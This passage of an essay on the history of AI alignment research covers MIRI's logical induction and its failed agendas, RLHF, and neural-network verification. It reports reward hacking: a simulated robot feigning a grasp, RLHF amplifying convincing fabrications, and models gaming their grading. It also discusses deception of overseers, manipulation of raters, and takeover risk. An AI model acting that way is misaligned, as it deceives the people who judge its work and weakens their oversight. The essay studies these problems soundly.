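Many other properties follow in the same way. Prices must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve requirements for good reasoning about logical facts, most of which others had already proposed. They designed their system to meet two of these, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and then proved that it meets the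 other ten. For example, in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability, and the price of a statement that nobody can prove or disprove never ends up at exactly 0 or 1.

They also proved that such a market exists, by describing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into one large firm in which later traders count for less and less. If any single trader could win without limit, so could the firm. On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot gain more than $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain then stays below

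$$\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots = 1,$$

so the firm cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the firm buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs nothing, so neither trade can bring a profit.

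To find prices close enough to these, the algorithm tries candidates one at a time and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements the firm trades in. A hundred statements have about $10^{30}$ combinations.

Even with unlimited computing power, we could conclude little from the guarantee about a real system on any particular day, whereas the thermostat's guarantee held from the first check. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, so it could price every statement at 50 cents for the first trillion days and still meet the definition.

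An engineer could replace the exhaustive search with something faster, but the theorem would not apply to the new program without a further proof. The result also concerns only beliefs, not goals, and an AI with excellent beliefs about logic could use them for any purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of logical uncertainty.

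### A theory that was never a blueprint

MIRI responded to complaints about practicality by saying that its theory should not be judged as a blueprint. Its researchers later called their aim "deconfusion", or replacing a muddled idea with one that people can reason about coherently, as mathematicians once did for infinity and physicists for electromagnetism. Yudkowsky compared AI alignment without such ideas to planning a Moon rocket without calculus. In 2016 he wrote that the techniques usable in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that the complicated parts would not carry over. On this view, the valuable part of logical induction is the idea of a market that no efficient trader can exploit, and the slow algorithm only shows that the idea is not contradictory.

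This deals with the objection about running time, but it makes success harder to recognize. A computer can check a proof, but no comparable test shows that researchers have become less confused, or that the added clarity will help them when they face a real system.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, tried to work out how research on these designs was supposed to help make AI safe. They found four different explanations in papers, forum posts and conversations, and reported that advocates had sometimes used more than one or hadn't made clear which they meant.

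| Account | What the theory would do | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Give some help, for example by exposing flawed ways of making decisions | It does not show that the work deserves priority, and the work might speed up AI in general |
| Deconfusion | Clear up concepts enough for people to notice, explain and fix safety problems | Other research also clears up concepts, and vague ones may be too remote from real systems |
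| Precise specification | Let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | Let people predict roughly how any advanced AI will behave, including an opaque one | The same objections, applied to a more demanding goal |

Rice and Manheim distinguish precise specification from prediction by how many AI systems a theory must cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets us understand and predict how at least one AI system will act, while prediction requires a theory that lets us do this for every AI system. If the most capable systems turn out to be opaque networks, a theory that explains one specially built AI protects people only if they use that AI, whereas a theory that could predict any AI would cover the networks too. But Rice and Manheim found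 no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was aiming at it. The independent researcher John Wentworth did argue for it. MIRI's own case therefore depended on either an analyzable AI that people would choose over its rivals or concepts that would still be useful for other kinds of AI.

The three stronger accounts also justify giving this theory priority only if safety research on ordinary machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Some critics thought the theory might even do harm. Wei Dai, whose ideas had helped start MIRI's work on decision theory, stopped working on the subject partly because progress might make AI more capable sooner.

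### A one-in-four chance of applying

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers on highly reliable agents. The reviews suggested that this work could do little to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other technical research. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

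In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, put numbers on his own doubts:

- about 25% that the work would apply to advanced AI systems at all;
- about 20% that a mature version would significantly help people to build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research;
- about 10% that it would do so once he took the other research into account.

Dewey thought the last figure was the one that mattered for decisions. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about an advanced AI if they could not explain what it was doing. But he knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him it had inspired them, but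 he found no example of anyone applying it. Much of the probability he did assign came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017.

Dewey was more hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that such an AI would need only a rough understanding of people to ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and that they could then correct its remaining mistakes. Dewey was about 75% confident that this or other research was more promising than MIRI's.

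Nate Soares replied for MIRI that he was worried about early choices that look small but cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, for instance, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. Soares did not expect anyone to write bug-free code for an advanced AI or to prove it safe. He also thought AIXI was a poor test, because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories have proved useful to people who build things.

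The C example shows that early decisions matter, but not that an abstract theory of agents would have led people to the right ones. The list of Shannon, Turing and Bayes also includes only theories that succeeded. Dewey's request for a precedent closer to AI seems fair to me, although I wouldn't expect so young a field to have many.

Dewey saw a reason not to rely too heavily on outside experts' low opinion of MIRI's research. A few philosophers who had studied its decision theory closely thought it a significant advance, yet it had won little support among philosophers in general, which he attributed to MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual way of writing. He knew of no similar praise from AI researchers for the rest of the programme, so he thought this explanation accounted for less of the low opinion there. Even so, he thought a 10% chance that the research would be very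 helpful was enough to justify continuing it at about its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do it.

### Whether a safe design could win the race

These arguments leave open what happens if somebody else builds a powerful AI first. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised this problem in 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He thought Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first because it was small, had set itself a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. If it did not finish first, he argued, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

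Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was itself an AI design problem, in which large parts of the design space were "crossed out as unstable". He argued that researchers who kept looking at their rivals and the clock would never see what the problem required. In the post itself, he suggested that people who feared losing the race had not really imagined making a fatal mistake themselves. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

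These replies give a good reason not to build an unsafe AI, but they do not answer Legg's objection, which was about what happens when other people build one. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* took that possibility more seriously. It argued that developers who ignored friendliness would probably beat a provably friendly design, and that even the friendly design would involve compromises and errors in practice. It advised the institute to also offer its theoretical insights to other AI researchers, who might use them in their own safety measures.

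In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo partly fits Soares and Fallenstein's chess analogy because it searched a tree of possible moves, as Shannon had proposed. But it relied on neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and nobody could tell from the weights why a network rated one position above another. The theory described what the networks were approximating but didn't show how accurate the approximation was.

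On LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started, one participant now thought he had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another replied that MIRI was always going to be at a disadvantage because it had few resources and had to choose a design it could predictably make friendly, while its competitors could aim mainly for capability. This second participant had therefore opposed MIRI's move into AI research from the start, and would have preferred it to look for another way to influence the outcome.

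This participant knew of only one other developed approach, Christiano's, which was meant to work with whatever AI technology won. Christiano joined the discussion and defended the modest target of an AI that wants to defer to people's views and roughly understands how they would want it to act in the meantime. The critic doubted that anyone could train an AI to do even this reliably, and imagined a case where it would fail. In this case, your AI receives an offer to merge with a trading partner's AI, and every second you spend thinking weakens your bargaining position. Your AI warns you not to read the arguments for the merger, because a superintelligence wrote them and they might manipulate you. The critic also asked how many people would keep a habit of deference that put them at a disadvantage if their AI gave them a persuasive argument for dropping it. Competition is therefore also a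 problem for approaches that accept neural networks, whenever safety slows the system down.

A third participant suggested MIRI study the strengths and weaknesses of modern networks and work out which parts of friendliness they would make easier or harder. The critic objected that researchers racing to the next milestone had little incentive to stop and work on the hard parts. The critic also thought that because MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, the people who trained neural networks had no particular reason to listen to it.

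## What became of that research once deep learning led?

MIRI responded to the success of neural networks within months of AlphaGo's victory by adding a second research agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the agenda, written by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. MIRI planned to spend about half its time on this agenda and the other half on its existing 2014 agenda on reliable agents.

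### Planning for learning systems

In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor explained that the new agenda assumed future AI would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning, and that AI with general human abilities might arrive within a couple of decades. Taylor was not confident that all the assumptions were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. The agenda was a hedge, and MIRI had not concluded that neural networks would become the dominant approach.

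The agenda listed eight problems.

| Problem | What a solution would do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Make a system notice when its training examples do not settle a new case, and ask a person |
| Robust human imitation | Make a system copy how a person does a difficult task |
| Informed oversight | Help a person judge a system's actions well enough to reward the right ones |
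| Generalizable environmental goals | Give a system a goal about the world, so that it gains nothing by seizing its own reward button |
| Conservative concepts | Exclude odd borderline cases, such as a toxic sandwich |
| Impact measures | Discourage large side effects |
| Mild optimization | Let a system stop once a plan is good enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove a system's reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources |

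Informed oversight became especially important later. Suppose a system writes stories, and a reader rewards it according to how good they seem. The system learns to write stories that get high ratings, but these are good stories only if the reader can tell good stories from bad ones. It might plagiarize, because it can copy a story more easily than the reader can find the original among everything ever published. A much more capable system might manipulate the reader.

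Existing work on the first problem shows the kind of guarantee that was available. In the simplest version, a system has a list of 16 possible rules for recognizing cats, and one of them is exactly right. For each picture, it applies every rule that has fitted all the labels so far. If those rules agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know" and a person supplies the label, which eliminates at least one rule. The right rule is never eliminated, so the system never gives a wrong answer and needs a person's label at most 15 times.

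The proof assumes the right rule is on the list. Taylor called this unrealistic because the rules have to fit inside the system, which cannot hold the whole universe. If the right rule is missing, all the surviving rules may agree on a wrong answer. The method also worked only for very simple kinds of rules.

Taylor was trying to weaken the assumption. Let P be the correct probabilities and Q the system's own, and suppose Q is never too low by more than a factor of k:

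$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k}P(f).$$

So if the system gives an event a probability of δ, the event's true probability is at most kδ. If k is 1,000, a system that keeps its estimated risk of catastrophe below one in a billion keeps the true risk below one in a million. Early results were promising in some settings, but Taylor had not finished the work, and someone would still have to justify the value of k for a real system.

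### A replacement for gradient descent

In 2017 MIRI began a third line of research, which soon became its largest. It was meant to avoid gradient descent, the standard way of training networks by making many small changes to their weights. Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for optimization, designed from the start so that people could understand and align the results. Benya Fallenstein had started a predecessor about three years earlier.

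Soares distrusted gradient descent because of an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced brains with goals that only correlated with this, and people now use birth control. Training a large network hard on one target might similarly produce a system that pursues another. He thought an advanced AI built on the principles of 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made such systems much more robust.

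MIRI's programme aimed for methods as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but it did not try to match machine learning in efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Soares said its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. People knew that gradient descent was broadly applicable because it had worked on many practical tasks. MIRI's algorithms had no such record, and Soares acknowledged that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with little demonstration to support it.

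This project was still more practical than the theoretical work of 2014. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like to reason mathematically about code. MIRI could therefore use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that an idea about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two possible outcomes, and MIRI could not tell in advance which it would get. In the first, its results would resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. This makes a calculation safer but no faster, so publishing such results would be unlikely to speed up AI. In the second,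 they would resemble probability theory, which helped researchers discover methods for recognizing cats, though it can't recognize them by itself.

Soares also cited researchers who said they thought more freely in private because they no longer had to consider how an idea might be misused before having it. Another reason was the time it took to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and called these drawbacks substantial.

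He also acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to producing general AI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it to deep learning. Many of his colleagues thought this at least plausible.

### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in an update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure which of three causes was responsible:

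- MIRI had carried out the project badly.
- The problem was too hard.
- The underlying theory was wrong.

If MIRI carried out the project badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try them again. Outsiders can't tell which happened because MIRI kept the technical work private. The team was also small and worked on the project for about three years, so its failure is weak evidence that nobody can build a transparent alternative to gradient descent.

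The failure is better evidence about the speed of the research, since Soares said MIRI gave up partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon it thought advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and some moved to new experiments. MIRI still published some theory, and its researcher Evan Hubinger surveyed eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, covering the main approaches based on existing methods. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other groups' work.

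### From research to persuasion

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and didn't find one. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now hoped above all for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2022 and 2023, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. One colleague disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's long-run advantage was research and that it could use its theoretical experience to help write safety standards.

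*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. MIRI's warnings were now mainly about neural networks, which it had once tried to do without. It spent about $7.1 million that year and held its first fundraiser in six years. It planned to hire more people for communication and policy in 2026 and continued to support a small amount of technical alignment research.

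### Christiano's alternative

In 2016 Paul Christiano instead asked researchers to plan for "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment means trying to align such a system using existing machine-learning methods.

Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, describes two positions that Christiano argued against. Some people thought they could do no useful work until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align, so people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Ngo thinks this framing left out a third possibility, in which developers build networks without understanding intelligence, but someone else's theory of intelligence helps align those networks.

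The weakness of every plan for a specially designed AI was that people had to be persuaded to use it instead of other kinds. Prosaic alignment avoided this problem, but its methods had to work on systems that nobody could analyze, so they depended on people being able to recognize good behaviour when they saw it.

### How training from human feedback works

The best-known method from this approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The version OpenAI used for language models has four steps.

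1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and people rank them.
3. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that agrees with the rankings.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

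The third step turns comparisons into numbers. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the method takes the probability that a person prefers A to be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

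In the fourth step, the developers subtract a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the model that the first step produced. If this step worked perfectly, it would multiply the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

This formula shows how much a mistake in the scores can affect the model. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are convincing inventions, and that the reward model scores them three points higher than honest answers because they impressed the human rankers. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of an invention by $e^3$, or about 20, and the share of inventions rises from 1% to 17%. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty, so training multiplies the odds by about 400 and the share rises to 80%. The weaker penalty also lets the model learn more from accurate scores.

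*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first applied the idea to simulated robots and video games. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for one. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game, were mixed. The method could also reward the wrong behavior. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

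Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the experiment that made the method famous, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for the written answers and 33,000 for the rankings to train a model called InstructGPT. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and preferred a version the same size as GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

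### The method at scale

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. According to Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, it combined techniques from InstructGPT and WebGPT, an earlier model that could browse the internet. DeepMind and Anthropic also used human feedback to train their own chatbots. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later concluded that a real chatbot needed it. Anthropic later had AI systems supply much of the feedback.

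Prosaic alignment came into wide use, which no analyzable design for AI had done. More than a billion people now use AI, and the best-known models have gone through some form of prosaic alignment training. The training gives no guarantee, however, and its early weakness remains. Christiano himself has warned publicly of a substantial risk that AI will take over. He worries, among other things, that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, so that they learn to game the grading.

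This is close to the problem that MIRI called "informed oversight" in 2016, a name it credited to Christiano, so both sides saw it early. The prosaic researchers had hoped to solve it with "scalable oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Ngo argues that human feedback was supposed to be a first step towards such methods, but that the next step essentially never came.

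### Which bet did MIRI lose?

Around 2021, a critic said that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost just as heavily. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, but thought the remark conflated two bets. The first was Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast that something other than neural networks or hand-written logical rules would reach milestones such as mastering Go. The second was MIRI's attempt to invent an alternative to deep learning that could be aligned, since it thought deep learning could not. MIRI expected this attempt to fail but thought the possible benefit made it worthwhile.

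Bensinger is right that a long shot isn't a mistake just because it fails. If you pay $1 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $100, you will probably lose, but the bet is good. This defence depends on the odds, though. In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that, with the right recruits, MIRI would clear up enough confusion in time, which is too vague an estimate to judge the bet by. An alternative to gradient descent is also much less useful if other people have almost finished building powerful AI with gradient descent, so a better forecast might have made the long shot look less attractive.

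Bensinger thought that only a third loss would matter, which would come if deep networks turned out to be easy to align, and he was as pessimistic about that as ever. Clara Collier criticized this steadiness in her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *Asterisk* magazine. She pointed out that MIRI's conclusion had not changed since 2008, although the technology had changed completely and language models absorb human values and ways of thinking from human writing. Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument, and that networks give even less reason for confidence because developers grow them instead of designing them.

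Sabien's reply explains why the conclusion survived, but an argument that applies equally to every kind of AI cannot draw much support from how any particular kind behaves. People who thought the evidence had changed could reasonably ask what would have changed MIRI's mind. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) interprets the same evidence differently, putting the risk lower than five years ago, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. But it estimates that only 10–20% of the necessary work is done and doubts that people will finish in time.

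### What the bet cost

Critics also say, with some justification, that the bet reduced MIRI's influence over the systems people actually built. MIRI was working on Haskell software that it would not show to anyone, while Christiano and his colleagues were developing a method that every leading company adopted. MIRI's secrecy must have widened the gap in influence.

MIRI was only partly responsible for this, though. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In 2017 it also gave OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on OpenAI's board. One of its reasons for not giving MIRI more was that few AI researchers supported the theory. Funding decisions based on such support make unpopular research less influential, whether or not it is correct.

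Sabien still considers the failed programme the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. David Manheim, who had analyzed the case for MIRI's theory with Issa Rice, gives a similar account of why the theory lost prominence. He says researchers understood the basics so poorly, and clarified them so slowly, that they stopped believing they could finish before systems based on language models overtook them.

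### Did the successful approach do more harm?

Ngo criticizes how the prosaic side used its influence, arguing that people who called their work alignment research did more than almost anyone to speed up AI. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued for larger language models partly because they would make alignment research easier. Geoffrey Irving took the case for language models to DeepMind and began its first large one. WebGPT attracted researchers who cared about alignment, on the argument that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Its software became part of ChatGPT, which then brought many billions of dollars into the field.

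Ngo complains that people set out to advance safety ahead of capability and did the opposite, mostly because they believed convenient arguments about what would have happened without them. He includes himself, having worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He now works on the kind of theory that MIRI started, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two approaches.

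One argument Ngo rejects concerns "overhang", which Christiano cited to defend his work on human feedback. According to this argument, if developers leave an easy improvement unused, somebody may make it later along with many others, and AI will then advance in a sudden jump, so it is safer to make the improvement now. Ngo objects that this works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later, and that people concerned with safety found reasons to speed up nearly every such factor.

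Christiano also thinks that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers with the result about the small InstructGPT model and the model more than 100 times its size. He assumes the larger model had already learned from good examples, but it was the original GPT-3, which had no such training. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure made a great difference, but not how much of that difference came from the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only learned from examples, and InstructGPT did better by a smaller margin. So Christiano's claim is less clearly wrong than Ngo suggests.

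Sam Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, defended the prosaic approach in an exchange with Ngo. Marks agreed that the overhang arguments look poor in retrospect and that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable. Marks thought the commercial effect was almost unavoidable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, and any real progress on them will improve the products. The question is whether the benefits outweighed that effect. Today's systems could do great damage but mostly don't, and they write out their reasoning in language that people can monitor, though both might have turned out differently. Marks also defended studying human feedback first, because nobody could tell whether debate added anything to it without knowing what it does alone.

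Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected, but said most of it looked like luck. He doesn't think anyone can reliably work out how history would have gone without this research. That is a fair warning, but it also applies to his own case, since somebody else might have trained a chatbot from human feedback a year or two later.

Defenders of MIRI make a more modest claim, that a failed theory does little harm. Ngo himself has said that MIRI's plan was one that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand agents, and when the researchers could not complete that step, they stopped. He also gives MIRI credit for withholding results that might have sped up AI. Jan Kulveit points out that nobody gets credit for this kind of restraint. In early 2023, his research group in Prague noticed some promising ways to improve language models and chose not to write them up.

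Wei Dai was less impressed that the research had failed gracefully. As he remembers it, around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team if the theory worked out, and he knows of no clear retraction until much later. Manheim disputes that this was ever a plan rather than a distant goal. If Dai is right, the research was harmless partly because it failed. MIRI also had effects unrelated to its theorems. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, whose investment firm became an early backer of the company.

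The theory may still be of some use for neural networks. Ngo hopes to use it to align networks that people have built without it, a possibility he thinks Christiano overlooked. When Marks questioned whether anyone could recognize real progress in such a field, Ngo named several researchers whose work he considers very important, but said his reasons were hard to convey. Another early contributor, whose main result MIRI's researchers used in a paper on cooperation between programs, doubts that the theory has much connection to the AI people are building now and calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

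## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

MIRI looked for an alternative to neural networks, and the prosaic researchers trained networks without guarantees. Verification specialists instead took already trained networks and tried to prove things about them, usually that for every input within certain limits, the output also stays within certain limits.

### Why exact checking is slow

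Once each of a network's units, or neurons, is fixed as on or off (outputting zero), the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly tell whether any input breaks the rule. If a unit could be either on or off, the checker can split the problem in two and check both cases, but it may then have to split each case again for the next unit. A network with n units can therefore lead to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the checker has to determine which.

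Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that exact checking is at least as hard as 3-SAT, by building 3-SAT problems out of network units. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "A or B or C" then becomes

$$1-\max(0,\;1-A-B-C),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all the conditions. The total can equal the number of conditions only if some setting of the variables meets every one of them. Anyone who could quickly check every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows how to do that, even after the discoveries of October 2026.

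The worst case need not be typical, though. Their program, also called Reluplex, puts off splitting. It stores each unit's input and output as separate numbers and lets them break the on-off rule temporarily. It repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, after splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could work out the state of all the others.

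### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had trained 45 networks that could replace the table and needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 units in six layers, whereas earlier verification tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 units. Each takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

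| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
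| The advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left (four versions) | 1 for each | Proved for all |
| With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large difference in height and earlier advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

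In the last counterexample, the network wrongly disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. But they judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so avoiding "clear" can be reasonable just after they have recommended a turn. In this case the specification was wrong, even though experts had written it for a system with only five possible answers.

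Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were strictly guaranteed. The proofs also don't show that the aircraft won't collide, which depends on how they move after receiving the advice. Still, the proofs cover every input in the range each property specifies, while an earlier certification method had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

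### Bounds, and why they get worse with depth

Bound propagation is a quicker but inexact method that passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the network adds the results, its output is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1.

The simplest form of bound propagation looks at each unit separately. Each can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the method bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The upper bound is valid, but it is twice what it should be because the method ignores that the two units can't both be on. If the specification requires the output to stay below 3, this bound proves that it does. If the specification requires the output to stay below 1.5, the bound is too loose to prove this, although the network does meet the specification.

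The error grows when the range passes to later layers. Suppose the network doubles the result, subtracts 1, and feeds it to another pair of units like the first. The true value after the subtraction is between −1 and 1 again, so the true output is between 0 and 1. But the method starts from a range of 0 to 2, which becomes −1 to 3. It calculates that one unit can reach 3 and the other 1, and adds these to get an upper limit of 4. Each further stage doubles the limit. After ten stages, the method gives an upper limit of 1,024 for a number that never exceeds 1.

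One remedy is to split the inputs, so that the checker treats positive and negative x separately. One of the first two units is then off in each half, and the limit comes out as exactly 1. But by the tenth stage the function has 1,024 straight pieces, so splitting until everything is exact brings back the original problem.

Another remedy is to pass on formulas instead of plain numbers. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the checker adds these two lines, x cancels, which gives an upper limit of 1 for the sum. This works at every stage of the example, but terms seldom cancel so neatly in real networks, so the best tools use such lines first and split only where they have to.

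These tools have improved a great deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of them answered all 186 questions in a standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, the times for a slightly smaller set totaled about ten days, and five questions went unanswered.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a property that allows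 only very small changes to the input may leave most units unable to switch.

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. To test them, the organizers included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with known answers, and one deliberately simple tool got 14 of them wrong. For most other questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false "proved" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions about two image networks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks, but its 77 additional proofs could still be wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Maurer recommended for software in 1979.

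### Randomized smoothing

Much of this work concerns attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a network give a different answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a guarantee that the answer will not change when the input changes by less than a stated amount. In 2019, neither exact checking nor bound propagation could provide this guarantee for networks good enough to handle ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

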